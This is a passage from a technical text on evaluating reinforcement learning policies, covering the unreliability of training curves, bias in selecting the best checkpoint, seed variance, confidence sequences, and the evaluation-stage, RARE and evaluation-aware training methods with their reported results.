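Many papers skip these tests and rely on the training curve, which plots the average return of recent training episodes against the number of training steps. Gros and colleagues checked how well such curves reflect a policy's real performance. They trained policies with the PPO algorithm for Racetrack and a grid navigation task called MinigridSafe, and with the SAC algorithm for a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah. After every training step, they ran separate episodes without exploration and calculated a 95% confidence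 interval for the policy's mean return.

The training curve mostly lay outside that interval, both with a single training seed and with the average of ten seeds. Shading the range between the best and worst seeds, as some papers do, did not help either.

Suppose a training curve averages the last 100 episodes, and the policy's success rate jumped from 60% to 90% halfway through them. The curve then shows about 75%, although no policy had that success rate. Exploration adds another error, because a car that sometimes accelerates at random crashes more often than the same car without the random actions. A confidence interval around the curve doesn't correct these errors, since it only shows how precisely the tester knows the average during training, not the current policy's success rate without exploration.

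The curve was also a poor guide to which policy to keep. On Racetrack and MinigridSafe, it peaked at a very different time than the results of the separate tests did, and the policy at its peak performed substantially worse than the best policy in those tests. This gap may be slightly exaggerated, because the highest of many test results is usually partly due to luck.

Gros and colleagues acknowledge that testing after every training step takes a lot of computation and may be impractical, so they recommend testing at regular intervals. They also looked for cases where the curve was good enough and found some, which they call rare. In these, the curve either nearly matched the tests or peaked at a policy about as good as the best one. But developers can't tell whether they have such a case without running at least some separate tests.

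For some purposes, the training curve is the right measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between evaluating a learning process and evaluating the policy it produces. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its owner cares about the rewards it collects as it learns and those it loses by exploring.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Software defaults often determine which policy is kept after training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the popular library Stable Baselines3 returns the last policy unless the user asks for separate tests. The libraries Sample Factory and RL Games keep the policy with the best recent training returns.

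They compared these two rules with a third, choosing the policy with the best result in separate validation tests. They trained PPO policies in seven simulated environments with 30 seeds each, then measured each policy's performance from 500 start states not used in validation. Each validation test used only five episodes, and the tests were spaced so that validation took about 20% of the resources used for training.

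On average, validation chose a better policy than either of the other rules in about 66% of comparisons. Its advantage depended on how far the current policy had fallen below the best one so far. The table shows this drop on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the current policy is the best so far and 1 means it is no better than the average so far.

| Drop below the best policy so far | Validation beats the last policy | Validation beats the best training returns |
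|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 66% | 75% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.75 or more | 100% | 92% |

Part of this pattern follows from the definition, since the last policy is bound to be a bad choice after a large drop. But the last policy was often good enough. In 20 of the 21 combinations of environment and training phase, it typically achieved at least three quarters of the possible improvement over the worst policy. Validation is therefore most valuable when training is unstable, which was more common in the more complex environments.

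Testing more often makes a short-lived peak less likely to go unnoticed, while running more episodes per test makes the ranking more reliable. Developers who can't do both can test in two rounds. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of balancing a pole on a physical cart, recommends short tests during training and a longer evaluation of the best candidates afterwards. It also describes the mistake of starting each test wherever training had left the cart, which favoured earlier policies. Using the same start states for every checkpoint prevents this and makes the comparison more precise, because no checkpoint gets an easier set.

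When each episode is expensive, developers may want to rank checkpoints without running them. *RACE* (2026) does this for robots by scoring each checkpoint's predictions on recorded successful episodes. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the rewards from the hardest recent training examples. Both methods reduce the need for test episodes, but neither runs the saved checkpoint. Recorded successes, for example, may not include situations caused by the robot's own mistakes.

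### Why the best score is too high

Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints that all have a true success rate of 0.80, and the developers test each one on 100 episodes. The standard error of each result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

The highest of 20 independent results is on average almost two standard errors above the true rate, so the developers would report a success rate of about 87% for the best-scoring checkpoint when its policy succeeds 80% of the time.

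An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this. With 89 or more successes, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval lies entirely above 0.80. A single checkpoint scores that high by luck only 1.3% of the time, but at least one of the 20 does so about 22% of the time.

The solution is to run the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes and report only that result. Its expected score is then 0.80, because luck in the first test does not affect the second. The fresh episodes need new random draws. If every checkpoint was tested on the same 100 obstacle layouts, the chosen one may suit those layouts in particular, and testing it on them again would repeat the error.

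A test that is far too small to measure a policy's performance can be good enough for choosing a policy. With five episodes per checkpoint, at least one of the 20 checkpoints would almost certainly succeed in all five, so the best score would be 100%. Tests of that size still worked well for Echevarrieta and colleagues, probably because the differences between their policies were often large compared with the noise.

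A recent robot benchmark shows the size of the problem in practice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, tested about 20 checkpoints per training run on 100 episodes each, in nine household tasks for a simulated humanoid. They compared each run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five:

| Method | Best checkpoint | Average of last five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT (imitation learning) | 74.0% | 67.9% | 6.1 points |
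| DP (imitation learning) | 61.1% | 55.7% | 5.5 points |
| CQN-AS (reinforcement learning) | 59.0% | 50.3% | 8.7 points |
| DEAS (reinforcement learning) | 54.4% | 40.8% | 13.6 points |

The choice of measure changed the ranking of ACT and DP on a plate-moving task. ACT led DP by 70.0% to 67.3% on the best checkpoint but trailed by 60.1% to 61.7% on the last five.

Luck explains only part of the difference. On the task of closing a dishwasher, DEAS reached 97.0% at its best checkpoints but averaged 27.2% over the last five. Sampling error can't explain a gap of 70 points, so the policies must have become much worse late in training. Zhang and colleagues report the average of the last five because they could fix that rule in advance. The rule allows a fair comparison of methods, but the average would badly underestimate a DEAS policy saved at its peak. Anyone using that policy would need a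 fresh test of that checkpoint.

The same error affects any choice of the best from many candidates. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) used a language model to generate new learning algorithms and selected the highest scoring. When evaluated again, the winners scored lower on seven of nine tasks, by up to 0.071 on the study's fitness scale. In Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about training language models with reinforcement learning, the order of the results changed when a test grew from 36 questions to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500.

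### Variation between training seeds

Even a fresh test measures the policy from only one training run, and results can vary greatly between seeds. Henderson and colleagues trained ten policies on Half Cheetah with the algorithm TRPO, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016.

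That p-value is probably too small. All ten runs came from the same algorithm, so a valid test would give a value that small only about once in 600 experiments. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, which is too few for any split to be that exceptional. The test probably treated the data as more independent than they were. The warning about averages of five seeds still holds, but significance tests on so few runs also call for caution.

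In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a larger scale by running each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. Published results for this benchmark mostly came from three or five runs, but a reliable median score across the games would have required 50 to 100. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and varies less from one set of runs to another.

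Agarwal and colleagues also found that the gap between a run's final performance and its maximum score during training could be larger than the gap between algorithms. In published results, the algorithm CURL outscored another algorithm, DER, but CURL's scores came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results.

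More test episodes can't replace more training runs. If K runs each get n test episodes, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{Kn}$$

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of true performance between runs and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10 around an average of 0.80. Five runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of about 0.048. Raising this to 10,000 episodes per run only reduces it to 0.045, but ten runs of 100 episodes reduce it to 0.034.

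The results to report therefore depend on the claim. Researchers comparing algorithms need the average over many runs and its uncertainty. A developer who plans to use one policy needs a fresh test of that policy, because the average over seeds also covers policies that nobody will use. Keeping the best of ten runs is also a form of selection, so the best run's original score is too high.

Recent papers still use few training seeds. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power systems, uses five, with 10 to 50 test episodes each. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses three and averages the last 25 evaluations of each run, of 100 episodes each. Using few seeds is especially risky when runs either succeed or fail completely. On one task in *RLDISCOVER*, a selected algorithm had a mean return of −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Two of the first three runs failed, but eight of the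 ten solved the task.

Some papers now choose a checkpoint on one set of tasks and report results on another. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compares checkpoints every 25 training iterations on 150 development examples, then tests the chosen one on 945 others. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, chooses checkpoints on validation tasks and reserves two benchmarks for the final result. It repeats the final evaluation three times and reports the standard deviation, which the paper notes describes only the variation between tests of one fixed checkpoint.

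### Checking a result while the test is running

As with the certification tests described earlier, an ordinary interval loses its guarantee if the tester stops as soon as the result looks good. The guarantee applies separately to each number of episodes n:

$$P(J \in I_n) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for each } n$$

Here J is the policy's true value and I_n is the interval after n episodes. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if sampling continues forever, the usual intervals can be certain to exclude the true value at least once. Random fluctuations in the average shrink with more data, but every so often one is larger than the interval allows. If a tester stops at such a moment, the reported interval excludes the true value, whatever its stated confidence level.

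The guarantee of a confidence sequence covers all the looks together:

$$P(J \in I_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The simplest way to build one is to plan a series of looks and divide the permitted error among them. The tester could look after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 episodes, and keep doubling. If the total error is 5%, the tester could allot 3.04% to the first look, a quarter of that to the second, a ninth to the third, and so on, which adds up to 5% over infinitely many looks. At 1,600 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 4.8 percentage points instead of the ordinary 3.4. Matching that 3.4-point margin would take about twice as many episodes.

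The margin depends heavily on the schedule. If the tester checks the results every 100 episodes and halves the permitted error probability each time, the margin never falls below about 6 points, because the stricter confidence level cancels out the benefit of the new data.

A second approach works like a series of bets and needs no schedule. To test whether the true success rate could be q, the tester predicts each episode from the earlier ones and multiplies the ratios of predicted probability to probability under q:

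$$M_n(q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\hat{p}_{i-1}^{\,x_i}(1-\hat{p}_{i-1})^{1-x_i}}{q^{x_i}(1-q)^{1-x_i}}$$

Here x_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p̂_{i−1} is the success rate predicted before episode i. M_n(q) is the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against q at fair odds. If q is the true rate, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the tester can reject any q for which the money reaches 20 and keep at least 95% confidence, no matter when the test stops.

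Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of its first 100 episodes, and each prediction is (earlier successes + 1) / (earlier episodes + 2). The values of q not rejected at that point run from about 65% to 91%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower, 71% to 87%, but it is valid only if the tester decided in advance to stop at 100 episodes.

A confidence sequence covers one fixed policy, so when training resumes and the policy changes, the next checkpoint needs a new sequence. If the developers then choose the best of 20 checkpoints, they must also divide the permitted error among the 20, or run a fresh test. Dividing the error widens even ordinary intervals. For a checkpoint with 87 successes in 100 episodes, the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval falls from 79% to 74%.

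The same problem arises with logged data. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, gives the example of someone who uses records of a friend's games to judge whether a different strategy would do better, and waits for more games if the two strategies' intervals overlap. Bongers and two colleagues are developing confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation. In a small grid game, the ordinary interval missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the chance that the confidence sequence ever missed it stayed within the permitted error. Their sequences are asymptotic, so the guarantee is approximate and needs a large sample.

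*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences without that approximation, but for a simpler problem in which each record contains a single decision and a reward between 0 and 1. Confidence sequences don't solve the problem of extreme importance weights for policies that act over many steps.

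## Steering training with evaluation results

Evaluation stages use test results to adjust later training, whereas checkpoint selection leaves training unchanged. In each stage, statistical model checking measures how well the current policy performs from different starting points. Training then resumes with more emphasis on the starting points where the policy performed poorly.

The method comes from Saarland University in Germany. In *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*, Meerkamp (2020) developed an early version for Racetrack, and a research paper followed in 2021. In *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) extended that paper to more learning algorithms and a second game. DSMC stands for deep statistical model checking, which is statistical model checking of a neural network policy.

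### How an evaluation stage works

Developers first divide the possible start states into regions. In these Racetrack experiments, the car can start at rest on any free cell of the map, and each cell is a region. The policy trains as usual for 10,000 episodes before the first evaluation stage.

In each stage, the tester runs the policy from one representative state per region and converts each result to a score E between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The probability of reaching the goal is already on this scale, but an average return needs rescaling. The scores guide the next 10,000 training episodes, and the next stage then updates them. With ten stages, training takes 110,000 episodes in total.

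One way to use the scores is to start more episodes in weak regions. If β(J) is the normal probability of starting in region J, the new probability is

$$p(J_i) = \frac{(1 - E(J_i) + \varepsilon)\,\beta(J_i)}{\sum_j (1 - E(J_j) + \varepsilon)\,\beta(J_j)}$$

where ε is a small constant. Suppose three equally likely regions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Without the constant, their weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.3. Dividing each weight by 1.3 gives the start probabilities:

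| Score | Start probability with ε = 0 | Start probability with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The 2021 version had no constant ε, so a region with a perfect score got no further starts until its score fell. A network can lose what it has learned about a region when it is no longer trained there, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The 2023 version sets ε to 0.2, which made training more stable.

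The scores can instead change how often the policy learns from old experience. Many algorithms save each transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. Evaluation-based replay gives each saved transition a priority

$$\delta = (1 - E(J_i) + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}$$

where J_i is the region in which that transition's episode started. The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to its priority. Setting α to 0 would make all priorities equal, and the experiments used α = 1. For the three regions above, with ε = 0.2, the priorities are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. The algorithm therefore draws a given transition from the weakest region 3.3 times as often as one from the strongest.

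The priority depends on where the episode started because a car can do better from a start cell only by acting better in the states that follow. Meerkamp also tried basing the priority on the car's position at the transition, but this often favoured transitions that taught the policy little.

Changing the start states works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but changing how past experience is replayed requires a replay buffer. Both methods resemble retraining on a verifier's counterexamples, except that an evaluation stage needs only simulated runs and produces estimates instead of proofs. Because the evaluation scores influence training, they can't also serve as the policy's final test.

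### Weak regions and proxy rewards

Evaluation stages address two faults of ordinary training. One is that a high average return can hide failures from a few start cells. Meerkamp built a map with a long, easy road and a short, narrow alley to show how such failures arise. The alley has few cells, and episodes that start there often last only a step or two, so the replay buffer contains very few transitions from it. The network regularly forgot what it had learned about the alley.

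The other fault is that the proxy reward differs from the real aim, which the stages can measure directly. Meerkamp first tried to remove this difference by training with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, without discounting. The car learned to drive reasonably well, then forgot everything within a few thousand episodes.

Meerkamp's explanation is that without discounting, neighbouring states and different actions have almost the same value, so small errors in the network determine which action looks best. A car that started one cell from the goal drove away from it. Three rules meant to stop the car from going back and forth did not solve the problem.

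However, evaluation stages leave the reward unchanged. If the proxy gives a fast, risky policy a higher value than a careful one, extra practice in a region can make the car better at fast, risky driving there. The method is therefore better suited to regions where the policy has learned too little than to regions where the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

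The 2021 experiments used three Racetrack maps. Barto-big is a standard map with a simple shape, while River and Maze have dead ends where the car must first drive away from the goal. Accelerations failed 50% of the time on Barto-big and River, and 10% of the time on Maze. The baselines were deep Q-learning (DQN), which trains a neural network to predict the value of each action, and a version of DQN that more often replays transitions the network predicted badly. All methods trained for the same number of episodes. Within each run they shared a random seed, so their first 10,000 episodes were identical.

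On River and Maze, evaluation stages cut the variance in return between start cells by up to about half. The average return also rose somewhat, so the variance did not fall merely because returns from good cells got worse. When the stages measured the probability of reaching the goal, that probability rose on the same two maps, most in the dead ends. On Barto-big, the stages brought no such gains over DQN. These figures are averages over several training runs.

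The table gives more detailed numbers from Meerkamp's thesis. It shows the probability of reaching the goal, averaged over ten runs, for ordinary DQN and for DQN with more starts in weak regions. The hard cells are the ones Meerkamp marked as difficult or interesting on each map. A model checker calculated the best possible results.

| Map | All cells, DQN | All cells, with stages | Hard cells, DQN | Hard cells, with stages | Hard cells, best possible |
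|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | 95.8% | 95.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Ring | 93.2% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 96.5% |
| River | 82.0% | 84.7% | 46.1% | 58.1% | 89.2% |
| Maze | 87.1% | 93.0% | 59.8% | 86.5% | 96.0% |
| Narrow alley | 97.4% | 98.6% | 32.9% | 74.1% | 79.8% |

An average over the whole map can hide much worse performance in the hard cells. In the narrow alley, DQN reached the goal in 97.4% of episodes over the whole map but in only a third of those that started in the hard cells. Adding replay priorities to the changed starts made little further difference, raising the result for the hard cells to 60.4% on River but lowering it to 84.8% on Maze.

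Meerkamp tested checkpoints of both methods at the same intervals, kept the best from each run, and retested it on 26,492 new episodes per cell, so luck in choosing the checkpoint does not inflate the figures. But all ten runs on each map continued from the same partly trained policy, so they may vary less than ten independent runs would.

The choice of maps matters more, because the large gains all come from maps that Meerkamp designed after trying a small standard one. On the standard map, the evaluation stages raised the average probability only from 92.67% to 92.83%, with a best possible value of 95.41%. Meerkamp then designed the River, Maze and narrow alley maps to test the method better. The results show that evaluation stages help when ordinary training neglects a difficult region, but not how often that happens in tasks that weren't designed to test the method.

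In the 2023 experiments, variance fell by at most about 40%, and the reduction was again clearest on Maze. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best of several training runs instead of the average, which makes every method look better than it would in a typical run, especially the methods whose results vary most between seeds. The 2021 averages are therefore better evidence of what a developer should expect from one run.

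The paper also reports results for two other algorithms. Dueling DQN, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, did about equally well over the whole Maze map with and without stages, but stages improved its results in the difficult areas. A2C, which trains a policy network using a second network that estimates values, could reach the goal on Maze only from nearby cells. It succeeded from a larger area when fewer training episodes started where it already did well, but it still did much worse than DQN. On Barto-big, where DQN had little room to improve, stages clearly raised A2C's probability of reaching the goal.

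The second game was a version of MiniGrid with six randomly moving obstacles. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, and hitting a wall or an obstacle ended the episode. Each grid cell was a region that included every direction the agent could face and every placement of the obstacles. Training lasted 40,000 episodes, with three stages.

With DQN, both uses of the scores improved the return and the probability of reaching the goal, especially in the narrow passages and the cells furthest from the goal. With dueling DQN, changing the replay raised the average probability of reaching the goal, while changing the start states left it about the same or slightly lower. Both changes helped in the difficult cells.

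### RARE: restarting from visited states

Evaluation stages need start states that cover most of the situations the policy will meet. If every race begins on one starting line, the method has few regions to choose from. *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* (Müller, 2022) addressed this by saving some of the states the car visited and starting later episodes from them. RARE, a 2024 method by Gros and colleagues, also restarts from saved states and estimates how much the policy could still improve from each one.

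RARE saves a visited state in an archive if the state seems useful for learning, either because the network's predicted value changes sharply from this state to the next in a way the reward does not explain, or because the state is unfamiliar. To measure unfamiliarity, RARE trains one network to predict the outputs of another with random weights, and the predictions are poor for rarely visited states. Before each stage, RARE reduces the archive to a fixed number of states that differ from one another, such as 151 on Maze. It then tests the policy from each of these and from the original start states.

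A policy with a low score may have no room to improve. In Meerkamp's narrow alley, a car that starts in the middle has to brake successfully five times, and each attempt fails 10% of the time. Even a perfect policy therefore gets out only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The original method keeps adding extra training from this cell long after the policy can no longer improve there.

RARE therefore uses regret, the difference between the best possible score E* and the current one. Since E* is unknown, RARE replaces it with the best score that any similar state has had in an earlier stage:

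$$\hat{R}(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_{\pi}(s)$$

If no similar state has a score yet, E_best is 1. Suppose the policy now scores 0.59 in the alley, equal to its best so far, and 0.75 at a bend where it once scored 0.95. The original method would give the alley more practice, because the policy's score there is further from perfect. The regret-based method would give the bend more, because its estimated regret is 0.20 and the alley's is 0.

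RARE also has to divide practice between the original start states and the archive. It gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = \begin{cases} (1-\psi)\,(\hat{R}(s) + \varepsilon) & \text{for an original start state} \\ \psi\,(\hat{R}(s) + \varepsilon) & \text{for an archived state} \end{cases}$$

where ψ is the policy's average score from the original start states, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. When the policy does badly from the starting line, the original start states get more weight. As it improves there, weight shifts to the archive. Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights gives the probability of starting an episode in that state. The paper prints a different denominator, apparently by mistake, and its probabilities do not generally add up to 1. A second version of RARE uses the weights as replay priorities and divides new episodes equally between original and archived states.

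Gros and colleagues illustrate the method on a Racetrack map where the car starts in one of two cells, far from the goal. The trained policies reached the goal with these probabilities:

| Method | Where training episodes start | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Original start cells only | 0.50 |
| Go-Explore | Archived states, mainly those visited least | 0.65 |
| RARE | Original and archived states, with more practice where estimated regret is high | 0.74 |

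Go-Explore is an existing exploration method that tries to cover as much of the state space as possible. It restarts from saved states but has no evaluation stages, so restarting accounts for much of the improvement over DQN on this map. The difference between 0.65 and 0.74 better indicates what the stages add, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

In the main experiments, RARE did about as well as the other methods on a version of River and better on Maze and on a longer map called Hansen-bigger. In a MiniGrid task with moving obstacles and a door to open, DQN never found the goal with either kind of replay. Go-Explore found it, but RARE did better.

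Gros and colleagues tested the regret estimate separately by replacing it with the original measure of weakness. They used a version of Maze with an added alley where even the best policy often crashes. Without the estimate, RARE practised too much in the alley. With it, the version of RARE that changes the start states had a higher return and probability of reaching the goal. The researchers designed the map to show this effect, so the size of the gain may differ on other tasks.

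Estimated regret can be low in a region the policy has never learned to handle, and this test does not cover that weakness. If a policy scores 0.2 in a region at every stage, and similar states have done no better, its estimated regret is 0 even if 0.9 is possible. Such a region gets extra practice after its first test, because E_best is then 1. After that, it gets only the minimum from ε. Developers should therefore look at the raw scores as well.

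The RARE averages leave out runs in which the policy never reached the goal. Suppose six of ten runs produce a policy that reaches the goal 80% of the time, and the other four produce policies that never reach it. The average over successful runs is 80%, but a developer who trains once should expect 48%. This exclusion applies to all the methods, so it favours whichever fails most often, which could be a baseline. Without the number of failed runs for each method, readers can't tell whether the exclusion overstates or understates RARE's advantage.

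### What the tests cost

The number of evaluation episodes is the number of states tested, times the episodes per state, times the number of stages. For a probability with an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 episodes per state. Meerkamp's Maze map has 606 free cells, so one stage takes 447,228 episodes. Applying the same calculation to the published settings gives these estimates:

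| Experiment | States tested | Stages | Evaluation episodes | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation stages, Maze | 606 | 10 | 4.5 million | 110,000 |
| RARE, Maze | 151 | up to 9 | 1.0 million | 100,000 |
| RARE, Hansen-bigger | 292 | up to 9 | 1.9 million | 100,000 |
| RARE, MiniGrid | 17 | up to 3 | 38,000 | 40,000 |

The RARE rows count only archived states, so the real totals are somewhat higher. When the papers give every method the same number of training episodes, they do not count these evaluation episodes. On Maze, the original method runs about 41 evaluation episodes per training episode.

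The extra computing time is much smaller than this ratio suggests, because evaluation episodes don't update the network and many can run in parallel. On Meerkamp's machine, one evaluation stage on Maze took about 230 seconds, while 1,000 training episodes took about 40. Meerkamp ran a stage after every 1,000 episodes, so evaluation took almost six times as long as training. With a stage every 10,000 episodes, as in the later papers, evaluation would add a little under 60% to the training time. A fully fair comparison would let DQN train for that much longer, which might close some of the gap.

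On a physical machine, each evaluation episode takes as long as a training episode. At one minute each, the 4.5 million episodes for Maze would take about eight and a half years.

Developers could probably evaluate with far fewer episodes. The Clopper-Pearson interval needs only about 400 episodes per state for the same error. The scores also don't need to be very precise, since they are only used to choose where the agent practises. With 50 episodes per cell, the error would be up to about 14 percentage points, but a stage on Maze would take 30,300 episodes instead of 447,228. Meerkamp argues that errors in individual stages even out over training because each new stage replaces the old scores. None of the studies reports how few episodes would be enough.

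The number of regions is harder to reduce. A Racetrack cell is a natural region, but the test covers only a car at rest in the cell, not one that enters it at speed 5. Dividing each of four variables into ten intervals would give 10,000 regions, which would require 7.4 million episodes per stage. RARE avoids this growth by fixing the size of the archive, but the results then depend on which states the archive keeps.

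Both methods also need to start episodes in chosen states. Most simulators can do this or can be changed to allow it. Where it is impossible, Gros and colleagues suggest training another policy to reach the chosen state first, which adds another learning problem. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that the early versions also needed a formal model of the task that a computer could run, because deep statistical model checking required one. PyDSMC now does the same kind of testing with an ordinary simulator.

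Neither method makes training itself safer. Gros and colleagues call their approach "risk-confronting exploration" because it has the car practise where it is likely to crash. In a simulator this uses only computing time, but on a real road it would cause more accidents than ordinary training.

### Later tests

Scherer (2025), in *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, combined RARE with the algorithms PPO and SAC and tested it in Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots have continuous positions and movements. The experiments also used rewards that arrive throughout an episode, although RARE was designed for tasks with rare rewards. In a task called Circle, RARE often raised the probability that the robot survived the episode, lengthened episodes, or made results less variable. The size of the improvement depended on the robot, the task, the reward and how well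 PPO or SAC did without RARE. Scherer describes the results for a second task, Goal, as preliminary.

This is useful evidence that the idea can work outside small grids, but Scherer's thesis also comes from Saarland University, and a co-author of the RARE paper reviewed it. No independent group seems to have published a replication of either method. A strong replication would use tasks designed by someone else, give the baselines the same total computing time, and include every failed run in the averages.

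## Training a policy to be easy to evaluate

Evaluation-aware reinforcement learning goes further than evaluation stages by changing the training objective. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum first posted the method in September 2025. They observe that existing ways of evaluating a finished policy often have high variance or bias. One response is to build a better estimator, but they also train the policy so that a particular evaluator makes smaller errors when assessing it.

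### The objective and its cost

Training maximises the policy's value minus a penalty for the evaluator's error:

$$J(\pi) - \beta E(\pi), \qquad E(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\left(V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s)\right)^2\right]$$

Here s is a start state and V̂ is the evaluator's prediction of its value. The evaluability coefficient β sets how much reward training may give up for a smaller error. With β = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

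Suppose one policy has a value of 60 and a mean squared error of 400, and another has a value of 55 and an error of 100. With β = 0.01, they score 56 and 54, so training favours the first. With β = 0.05, they score 40 and 50, so training favours the second. With β = 1, both score below zero, so they lose to a policy that never moves the car off the start line, because its return is always 0 and easy to predict.

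A β that suits one task may not suit another, because the penalty grows with the square of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the value but quadruples the penalty. The experiments used β values of 0.01 and 0.1 for simple video games and 0.0005 for simulated robots.

If the evaluator stays fixed, a larger β cannot raise either the return or the error of the best policy. Let J₁ and E₁ be the value and error of the best policy for β₁, and J₂ and E₂ those of the best policy for a larger coefficient β₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other under its own coefficient:

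$$J_1 - \beta_1 E_1 \ge J_2 - \beta_1 E_2, \qquad J_2 - \beta_2 E_2 \ge J_1 - \beta_2 E_1$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels J₁ and J₂ and leaves

$$(\beta_2 - \beta_1)(E_1 - E_2) \ge 0$$

so E₂ is at most E₁. The first inequality then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ β₁(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so J₂ is at most J₁.

The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each β. Deshmukh and colleagues also trained policies on small random problems with five states and two actions. Averaged over 1,000 problems for each β, neither the return nor the error rose as β increased.

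The proof no longer applies when the evaluator learns alongside the policy. A better evaluator can reduce the error without any change in the policy, so reducing the error does not necessarily lower the reward.

### Short test runs and a learned evaluator

The evaluator needs new information about the policy at every update, so the tests must be quick to run. They use an assessment environment, a small set of scenarios in which the policy runs for only a few steps. The policy must be able to interpret states in both the assessment and deployment environments, and every action available in assessment must also be available in deployment.

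For the main experiments, Deshmukh and colleagues picked five assessment start states from those that an ordinarily trained policy had visited. The policy runs from each one for 10 steps in the video games and 25 steps in the robot tasks. One scenario in the game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, tests whether the chicken moves forward while the road is briefly clear. A scenario in Space Invaders begins with a fireball heading straight for the player.

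The evaluator is a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input matter for each prediction. Its input consists of the five start states, the five returns, and the state whose value it has to predict. The paper's theoretical analysis uses a simpler evaluator, which takes a weighted average of the values at the k assessment states:

$$\hat{V}^{\pi}(s) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(s, s_i)\, V^{\pi}(s_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(s, s_i)}$$

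where f measures how similar two states are. If a state is twice as similar to an assessment state with a value of 90 as to one with a value of 60, the prediction is (2 × 90 + 60)/3 = 80.

An appendix derives an upper bound on the return a policy can have at a given error under this simpler evaluator, but the bound is wrong. Because the predictions are weighted averages, adding 100 to the value of every state also adds 100 to every prediction. The return rises by 100 and the error stays the same, so limiting the error alone does not limit the return. The proof about β does not depend on this bound.

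Each round of training begins with runs in both environments. A buffer stores the start state and return of each deployment run, along with the same policy's assessment results. During a warm-up period, the policy learns from reward alone so that an untrained evaluator's errors don't affect it. After the warm-up, each round trains the evaluator on data from recent policies, then updates the policy using the reward minus the penalty.

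The penalty can change how the policy behaves in both environments. Training can bring the deployment returns closer to the prediction, or change the assessment returns so that the prediction becomes more accurate. The penalty is the same for overestimates and underestimates, so it does not directly encourage a policy to look better than it is, as a reward for satisfying a grader can.

Earlier researchers tried to judge policies from a few states. In *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020), a network learns which artificial states to use and predicts a policy's return from the policy's outputs in those states. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) reports that a policy could learn optimal behaviour for a simulated swimming robot by knowing how to act in only three such states, and for a one-legged hopping robot in five. It also notes that different policies may need different states.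 The fixed assessment states in evaluation-aware learning may therefore not suit every policy, and Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way of choosing these states.

### Results in games and robot simulations

Deshmukh and colleagues used A2C to train policies on three simple video games (Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders) and three simulated robot tasks (HalfCheetah, Reacher and Ant), with 20 training seeds for each. Each update used 6,400 ordinary steps and 50 assessment steps in the games, and 20,480 ordinary steps and 125 assessment steps in the robot tasks, so the assessments increased the number of environment steps by less than 1%.

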